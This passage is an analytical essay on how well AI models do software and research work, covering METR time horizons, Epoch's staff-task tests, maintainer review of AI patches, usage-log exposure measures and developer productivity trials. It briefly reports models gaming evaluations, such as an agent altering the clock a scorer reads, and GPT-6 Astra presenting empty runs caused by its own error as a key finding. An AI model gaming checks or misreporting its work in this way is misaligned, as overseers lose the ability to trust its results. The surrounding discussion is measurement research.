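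The gap can be wider for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes in METR's evaluation. In a later note for METR on the method's limits, Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors matter a lot and are hard to spot. METR can't measure horizons at 99% because it would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, and if even 2% of them were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

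At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Retrying after a failure therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. A developer who learns which tasks her agent reliably handles could safely delegate a good deal of work well above its 80% horizon.

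### The longer tasks of November 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). GPT-4's was about four minutes. Growth then sped up. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. By March, Cotra had raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

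In May METR added a warning to its time-horizon chart that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because the test suite had too few long tasks. METR's update, published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task models can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate gives tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate of doubling every seven months.

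Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer. AI companies train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. This is much harder when nobody can quickly judge an attempt. METR's update therefore includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR chose these tasks because they bear on AI research, and neither is ordinary programming. But a developer deciding what a customer needs also has no quick way to check the answer, and that part of the job probably resembles METR's design task more than SWE-bench.

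### How much the horizons can bear

METR's time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because of saturation, which means that a model solves so much of a test that its remaining failures reveal little about its limits. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Results on a handful of the longest tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon from 10 hours to 40.

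Some of the human times are experts' estimates, which METR uses when too few people finished a task or nobody tried it. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%, and it is much higher among long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that.

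*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the numbers to allow for these problems. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks alike changes every model's horizon by the same proportion, which leaves the slope of the trend unchanged. The slope could change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are by a larger factor than the short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

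Some models succeed by exploiting the test. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might alter the clock that the scorer reads. METR searches for such exploits using models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before any scores are changed. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was 5.7 hours with exploits counted as failures and about 13 hours with them counted as successes. Counting them as failures is clearly right for measuring useful work, but the estimate then depends on the reviewers having caught nearly all of them.

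METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned this assumption and estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly harder for a model than one that takes 3, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve predicted held-out tasks better than a refined version of METR's formula on all twelve measures.

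This correction matters mostly for models of the GPT-4 era, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates of each model's underlying ability match METR's published horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its horizons in minutes are wrong. But nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks that take weeks or months. If it flattens again there, horizons could rise quickly with little real improvement, and if it steepens, they could barely rise despite rapid progress.

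Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some other kinds of work. Kwa notes that horizons for using a computer by sight, as a person does, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that a job's price on SWE-Lancer didn't predict whether a model would succeed at it. He would have expected price to follow an engineer's hours and says he still doesn't know why it made no difference. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates are 33 to 41 times longer than the task lengths OpenAI and Google report from their own use, though Naam inferred those estimates from Epoch's index.

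Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon holds up for software projects lasting several months. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, because each step depends on the last, but people can split a month-long project into pieces, such as a checkout page and an inventory screen, and work on them at the same time. If most large projects are bundles of week-long tasks, agents that can reliably do a week's work might manage projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra expects this to work surprisingly often but not always, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Kwa is more cautious and points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, since a model that fails half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. These questions can't be answered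 with METR's suite, because all its tasks are self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person.

### Real work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

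Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), at 65% each. That score means the work met 65% of the items on the graders' list, and it often missed the hard ones. A task with this score still failed, since a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those empty runs as a key finding about the models. An automatic check for a completed experiment and a written report would probably have passed this work.

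Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

That result is less discouraging than it sounds. The models did better on the coding and data analysis parts than on the open-ended ones. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the October test, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and staff had started to hand over some of that work. A test that drops tasks as models master them will always show models falling short. The sample is also small, and Epoch is a research group, so the tests cover little of what developers at a bank or a games studio do. Still, the test comes closer than SWE-bench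 to showing whether a model can do the work an employer needs, because people who know what good work looks like checked the results item by item.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

An open-source project's *maintainers* are the developers who decide which changes to merge into the shared code. In a METR study from March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI systems as though deciding whether to merge them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. After allowing for that, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. Reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months,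 METR Study Shows*.

The models in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest ones may well write cleaner patches. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would have read the maintainer's comments and revised the patch. A rejected patch could therefore be ten minutes' work away from acceptance. In a smaller METR trial in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the projects' tests on 38% of 18 real tasks, but none was ready to merge without changes. Either an agent has to do the remaining work by responding to comments, or a developer has to do it instead of writing code.

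A pass shows that a model can solve a specified problem, in code it has been given, well enough to satisfy an automatic check. For writing and repairing code of that kind, this is strong evidence for the first step between a model's ability and a change in jobs, and much better evidence than a rater's opinion. But by the time a problem reaches a benchmark, someone has noticed it, described it, decided that it was worth solving and written the tests. SWE-bench includes only reports that ended in an accepted fix with tests attached. It leaves out complaints that turned out to be about a different program and features that the team debated and then dropped.

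Passing a benchmark task also doesn't show that the next developer will understand the code, that the change fits the company's plans for the system, or that anyone is prepared to take responsibility if it breaks. A model could score 100% on SWE-bench Pro without conferring with a customer or training a user, both of which O*NET lists among a developer's tasks.

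## Records of what people use models for

Companies that sell language models can see in their logs whether programmers use them at work, which benchmarks can't show. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published studies of their logs. Programming accounts for roughly a third of use in Anthropic's records but about 4% of messages in OpenAI's, so estimates of its share depend heavily on whose records a study uses.

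### From a conversation to a task

The Anthropic Economic Index began in February 2025 with a paper by Kunal Handa, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, who analysed about four million conversations with Claude. A program called Clio sorts the conversations. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), Clio turns the text of each conversation and each O*NET task description into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings, and assigns each conversation to the nearest task. If someone pastes in a payroll script and an error message, the nearest task is probably correcting errors in a program, which is listed under computer programmers. Anthropic adds up the conversations by task, then by occupation, then by broad occupational group.

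In that first release, 37% of conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which include developers, programmers and data scientists. About 3.4% of American workers have such jobs. Handa and colleagues also used a model to classify how people were working, and it labelled 57% of conversations as assisting the user and 43% as automating the task.

Anthropic has since published four more releases, the latest covering February 2026. The last three separate Claude's consumer site from enterprise traffic, in which a company's own software sends requests to the model. Yin and Ogut put the share of computer and mathematical tasks at 32% on the consumer site and 52% in enterprise traffic, about nine and fifteen times the share of workers in those occupations. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs, but their tasks account for 0.7% of conversations.

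Programming makes up a much smaller share of recorded use for ChatGPT than for Claude. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in a 2025 study with OpenAI, found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming. Their data came from consumer accounts and excluded business subscriptions and the traffic that coding tools send directly to OpenAI's models, so it missed much of what professional programmers do. ChatGPT users were also sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 4.2% of that is roughly 750 million. Comparing the shares for Claude and ChatGPT therefore shows something about how the two companies' customers differ, but not much about how many programmers use either product.

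### The observed exposure formula

Counting conversations measures how much people use a model for an occupation's tasks. It doesn't measure how much of the occupation that use covers, since a million requests to fix bugs still concern one task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study published by Anthropic, try to measure the second thing. Their method has four steps:

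1. **Filter.** A task can count only if it passed the 2023 halving test, with or without added software.
2. **Minimum use.** The task must have enough work-related use in Claude's records, which come from August and November 2025. Below the minimum it scores zero.
3. **Weight.** Automating use counts in full and assisting use counts half.
4. **Average.** The task scores are averaged over the occupation, weighted by the share of working time that each task takes.

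If *a* is the share of a task's use that is automating, a task that passes the first two steps scores *a* + (1 − *a*)/2. Suppose that correcting errors takes up 30% of a programmer's time, that the 2023 ratings class it as feasible and that Claude's users do it often enough to pass the minimum. If 60% of that use is automating, the task scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and it adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the occupation's score. An invented programmer with four tasks might look like this:

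| Task | Share of time | Feasible in 2023 ratings | Enough use | Automating share | Task score | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write new programs | 40% | Yes | Yes | 80% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Correct errors | 30% | Yes | Yes | 60% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Agree requirements with managers | 20% | No | Yes | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Write user instructions | 10% | Yes | No | 40% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the programmer's observed exposure is 0.60. If a few more people used Claude to write user instructions, that task would pass the minimum and its score would rise from 0 to 0.70, bringing the total to 0.67. If ten times as many people used it to correct errors, the total wouldn't change. People already use Claude to prepare for talks with managers, but none of that use counts because the raters in 2023 thought a model couldn't halve the time the task takes.

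Because assisting use gets half weight, an occupation whose members used Claude for every task, but always kept working on the answer themselves, would score 50%. This weighting is reasonable for predicting displacement, and Massenkoff and McCrory present the measure as one of displacement risk, but assisting use can also lead to job losses.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgement call. They tried many alternatives and found that occupations came out in nearly the same order each time. This supports the ranking more than it supports a figure such as 75%, because a different weight for assisting use could change every score substantially without changing the order.

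### Three-quarters of a programmer's job

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in records of Claude use.

The 75% score for programmers is consistent with rather different working weeks. If all the use were automating, the covered tasks would take up 75% of a programmer's time. If the covered tasks took up all of it, half the use would be automating and half assisting. Nobody has measured how many programmers work in either way, and many of the requests behind the score must come from software developers. Massenkoff and McCrory split the counts between tasks with nearly identical descriptions, which avoids crediting one occupation with all of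 the bug reports but doesn't show who sent them.

Computer and mathematical occupations score 94% on the 2023 ratings but only 33% on observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory take the difference as a sign that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But part of the gap arises because observed exposure counts assisting use at half weight. If everyone in the group used Claude for all their work, but only as an assistant, the group would score at most 50%. The 33% could therefore describe a group that uses Claude for anywhere from a third to two-thirds of its working time. Observed exposure also leaves out the group's use of ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot. The gap between what models could do for programmers and what programmers use them for is real, but it is probably much smaller than 61 points.

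The filter is also a problem for this comparison because a task that the 2023 raters rejected can never count as covered, so observed exposure can't rise above theoretical exposure, however people use the models. Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed use to grow until it fills the theoretical area. If coding agents have since made some rejected tasks feasible, the measure would miss any growth in use on those tasks. In support of the filter, 97% of Claude use falls on tasks rated feasible, and 68% on tasks rated feasible for a model alone. These figures do test the filter, since they were calculated before any filtering. But a high figure was likely, because code makes up so much of Claude's traffic and the 2023 rubric gives writing code as its prime example of a feasible task. On Mouchel and colleagues' harder test, the 2023 ratings did barely better than chance.

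Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with BLS's job projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every ten points of observed exposure. There is no such relationship with the 2023 ratings alone, which is an argument for adding the usage data. But the relationship is weak. The difference between no exposure and the programmers' 75% corresponds to 4.5 points less growth over the decade, while BLS's projections for programmers and software developers are 22 points apart.

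### Unemployment and new hires

To look for effects on jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory matched their scores to the monthly US household survey and compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. Before ChatGPT came out, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Since then, the gap in unemployment between the two groups has grown slightly, but the increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have seen unemployment in the exposed group double from 3% to 6%. Unemployment across the economy also doubled in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

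Massenkoff and McCrory's test of the most exposed quarter of workers could have missed a collapse confined to programming. Coders, as Crane and Soto define them, are about 3.7% of American workers, so they make up at most about 15% of that quarter. Their unemployment rate would have to rise by nearly seven points to raise the whole group's by one. Massenkoff and McCrory also tested narrower groups, down to the most exposed 5% of workers, and found unemployment flat or falling. That makes a hidden collapse less likely, though the narrowest group also includes customer service staff and data entry clerks.

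Unemployment is also flat among workers aged 22 to 25, but people who have never had a job often don't count as unemployed from any occupation, so Massenkoff and McCrory looked at new jobs instead. Each month about 2% of young people start a job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate has stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. On average, the rate for exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release is 14% lower than in 2022. This fall is barely statistically significant, and there is no such fall among workers over 25.

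This agrees with a decline in young workers' employment that other economists found in payroll records. Massenkoff and McCrory caution that the young people concerned may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to school, and that surveys record job changes less reliably than they record jobs. The exposed occupations include far more than programming, so the 14% doesn't measure a fall in the hiring of junior developers.

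### Microsoft's records give a different ranking

Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft published a rival measure in July 2025, based on 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Copilot, the company's general chatbot. For each conversation they identified what the person was trying to do and what the chatbot did. When someone asks how to fix a printer, the person is repairing equipment and the chatbot is giving technical advice. In about 40% of conversations the two sets of activities didn't overlap. The score for an occupation combines how common its activities are in the records, how often the chatbot completed them and how much of each activity the chatbot could handle.

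Interpreters and translators ranked first on this measure. Computer and mathematical occupations scored high as a group, but neither software developers nor computer programmers were in the top forty. Programmers rank first on Anthropic's measure.

The most obvious reason for the difference is the product. The study covers the Copilot chatbot that Microsoft attached to its search engine, but not GitHub Copilot, the company's separate coding assistant. Programmers who use Microsoft's products for code mostly use something other than the chatbot. The unit of measurement also differs. Tomlinson and colleagues matched conversations to a few hundred general activities that many occupations share, so a developer's score rises when anyone asks Copilot to look something up. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks specific to each occupation, and large numbers of people go to Claude for code. Anthropic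 also gives weight to uses that automate a task, which widens the difference because people hand over a whole piece of code much more often than a whole sales call.

Yin and Ogut tested how much such differences affect research on jobs. They estimated one statistical model of employment from 13 million survey records from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the usage data in the exposure score. Across ten sources from Claude and Copilot, the estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Swapping Claude's consumer conversations for its enterprise traffic reversed the sign of the effect in every release, although the model, the classifier and the list of tasks were the same. The estimated drop in employment from a typical increase in exposure was 0.12 points with the first consumer release and 0.22 points with the latest.

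They attribute this to who uses each platform. To correct for it, they divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. For computer and mathematical occupations on the consumer site, that ratio is about nine. After the correction, the effect on employment shrinks by 93% with Anthropic's data and is no longer distinguishable from zero. It shrinks by 42% with Copilot's data, because Copilot users' occupations are closer to those of the workforce. The link between observed exposure and BLS's projections weakens by 45%. If a government divided a $10 billion retraining fund according to the uncorrected ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the corrected ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

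The correction seems too strong for programmers. Their ninefold overrepresentation partly reflects Anthropic's choice of products and customers, and removing that part is right. But programmers may also use AI at work far more than cooks do, and dividing by nine removes that difference too. The difference is irrelevant to what Yin and Ogut call true exposure, the share of a job that AI could help with or take over, but it matters to anyone who wants to know where AI has already changed daily work. Yin and Ogut's reconstruction may also overstate how much the published measure depends on Claude's customers, because it weights occupations by conversation shares, whereas the published measure stops counting once a task passes its minimum. Still, the reversal of sign between two parts of the same company's data is a strong reason not to base an estimate of job losses on one platform.

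### How long agents work unaided at OpenAI and Google

Reweighting usage records can't correct for the fact that they count a conversation whether or not the answer was any good. If a developer asks three times for a fix and gives up, Clio counts three uses. OpenAI has gone further for its own staff by estimating how often agents succeed at what researchers ask of them. It published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report under the same title on 18 November. OpenAI counts people who build its research infrastructure as researchers, so a good part of the work is software engineering.

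An AI classifier reads the record of each session, decides whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, takes the 25% as a sign that agents struggle with core software engineering. But writing that code is a rather specialised part of software engineering, where small losses of speed matter a lot, and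 it is probably harder than most commercial programming.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure model improvement alone. If staff learned which tasks agents handle well, the rates would rise even if the models hadn't improved. If they started handing over harder tasks, the rates would understate the progress. The classifier could also put a success in the wrong band by mistaking a one-hour task for a three-hour one.

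Agents can be useful even when they need human help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, though running time is a weak indicator of output quality. Some human work shrank, with attendance falling at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. One team stopped holding them and put the time into other improvements. High-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output.

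The technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that METR-style horizons are 33 to 41 times longer than horizons in real work. Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which is dated 13 October in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. His ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models are more than six hours. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

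OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. If METR's curve also holds for delegated work, and tasks sit in the middle of their bands (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), two success rates are enough to fix the curve:

| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

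The 80% figure for October is close to Naam's and has hardly moved since March, but the 50% horizon grew more than 2.5-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. Naam's point about the size of the gap holds at either level, because METR's newest horizons, at about a working week, are still nearly twenty times OpenAI's 50% horizon. His point about slow growth holds only at 80%. These are extrapolations from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the bands that OpenAI reports.

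Naam answers three objections in an addendum: the index he used to infer the benchmark horizons may be unsuitable, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks given to agents may be impossible. I think the last matters most for interpreting his numbers.

Suppose that 15% of requests can't succeed unaided, whatever their length, because the instructions left something out or data were missing. An agent would have to finish 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a very capable agent's 80% horizon would fall sharply. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but employers can't. Naam's figures are therefore the better guide to how long a developer can leave an agent alone, and METR's to what it can do with a well-posed problem.

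Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the objection about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the share of research and development work that AI performs, not a task length. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August by that measure, up from under 1% in February, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although agents were automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

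## Experiments on programmers at work

Usage records show what developers use a model for, but not how long the same work would have taken them without it. A randomised trial can measure the difference in time. Researchers randomly choose which developers, or which of their tasks, get the AI tool, so a large gap between the two groups probably comes from the tool. In these trials a task is a single job, such as fixing one bug, rather than an entry in O*NET.

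### Trials of early coding assistants

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first trials, run in May and June 2022. The researchers hired 95 freelancers through Upwork to write a small web server in JavaScript, and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The freelancers could see the twelve automatic tests that their server had to pass. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours. In each group, 35 people finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

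Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster", but someone who needs 55.8% less time is working about 2.3 times as fast. The task would pass the 2023 halving test. It was also unusually self-contained, since the server didn't have to handle real network traffic or fit into an existing system. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. ANZ Bank in Australia ran a similar test of Copilot on its own programmers, and *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that their productivity rose by 42% on average.

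In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead. They analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 with a total of 4,867 developers. Each company gave some developers, chosen at random, access to Copilot weeks or months before the rest. The researchers counted *pull requests*, which are batches of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review.

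Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up after two weeks, and the share rose to 42.5% only after two more emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of using Copilot rather than of being offered it. They essentially divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. For example, if an offer raises a group's output by 10% and the share of people using the tool by 40 percentage points, the estimated gain for those who took it up is about 25%. This method works only if the offer had no effect on the output of those who ignored it.

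The combined estimate was 26% more pull requests a week for developers who used Copilot, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Microsoft's developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so 27% is roughly one extra every four weeks. Newer and more junior staff there were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from it.

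The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by about 17%. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Under cautious assumptions about who had used Copilot, the estimated effect in that trial was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a very large margin of error. Including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

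Google tested its own tools in the summer of 2024. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers each to add a service for logging messages to ten files of unfamiliar code. Half could use three AI features, including one that edited code from written instructions. Engineers with the AI features took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the others. After adjusting for seniority and for how much each engineer normally codes, Paradis and colleagues estimated that the features cut the time by 21%, but the interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more. Senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more than junior ones, the reverse of the pattern at Microsoft, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

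Google's result is closer to those of the three-company trials than it looks, because a developer who completes 26% more pull requests in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each. For assistants of 2022 to 2024 in large companies, a time saving of around a fifth is a reasonable central guess, and the freelancers' 55.8% is probably too high.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) saw weaknesses in both kinds of trial. Writing a simple web server is unlike most development work, and models had probably trained on a lot of similar code. Pull requests are real work, but their number can rise just because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers wanted real tasks that developers had defined before knowing whether they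 could use AI.

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict quality standards. Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work, and estimated how long each item would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to choose whether the developer could use AI on each item. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including any revisions after review.

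The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists METR asked predicted an average saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

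Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their code thoroughly, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and old, and developers reported that the models performed badly on them. Good changes often depended on knowledge nobody had written down. The models' output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI code. Finally, developers expected too much of AI and kept using it when they could have worked without it.

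The screen recordings fit this account. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and sitting idle. Becker and colleagues found evidence against some of the obvious explanations for the slowdown, including an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. Others remain possible. For example, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI, so they may have done somewhat more than the task required.

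Sixteen developers are too few to test the explanations separately, and one trial is weak evidence about the result of another. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, in which case the result of a repeat could be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The tools are also nearly two years old, so the 19% figure is no guide to what Claude Fable 5.2 does for the same people, though the finding about the developers' mistaken beliefs is more durable.

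### Why developers' own estimates are weak evidence

Developers have misjudged AI's effect in both directions. Peng and colleagues asked their freelancers how much Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity. The average estimate was 35%, far below the measured effect. Freelancers who had just used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it, so they apparently learned little from using it about how much it had helped.

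Developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to judge AI's effect by imagining how the work would have gone otherwise. The developers in METR's study were fairly good at forecasting how long each task would take, which they had practice in, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel quicker than it was.

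METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, which would cut the time for each task by two-thirds. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. For March 2025, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times. Developers in the trial, which ran around then, had expected a similar gain in speed (24% less time, or 1.3 times as fast), but METR measured them as slower.

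METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Agents improved greatly between the two dates, so one would expect reported gains to rise. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and nobody can check the size of the reported gains against a measurement.

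### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks, and many now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference.

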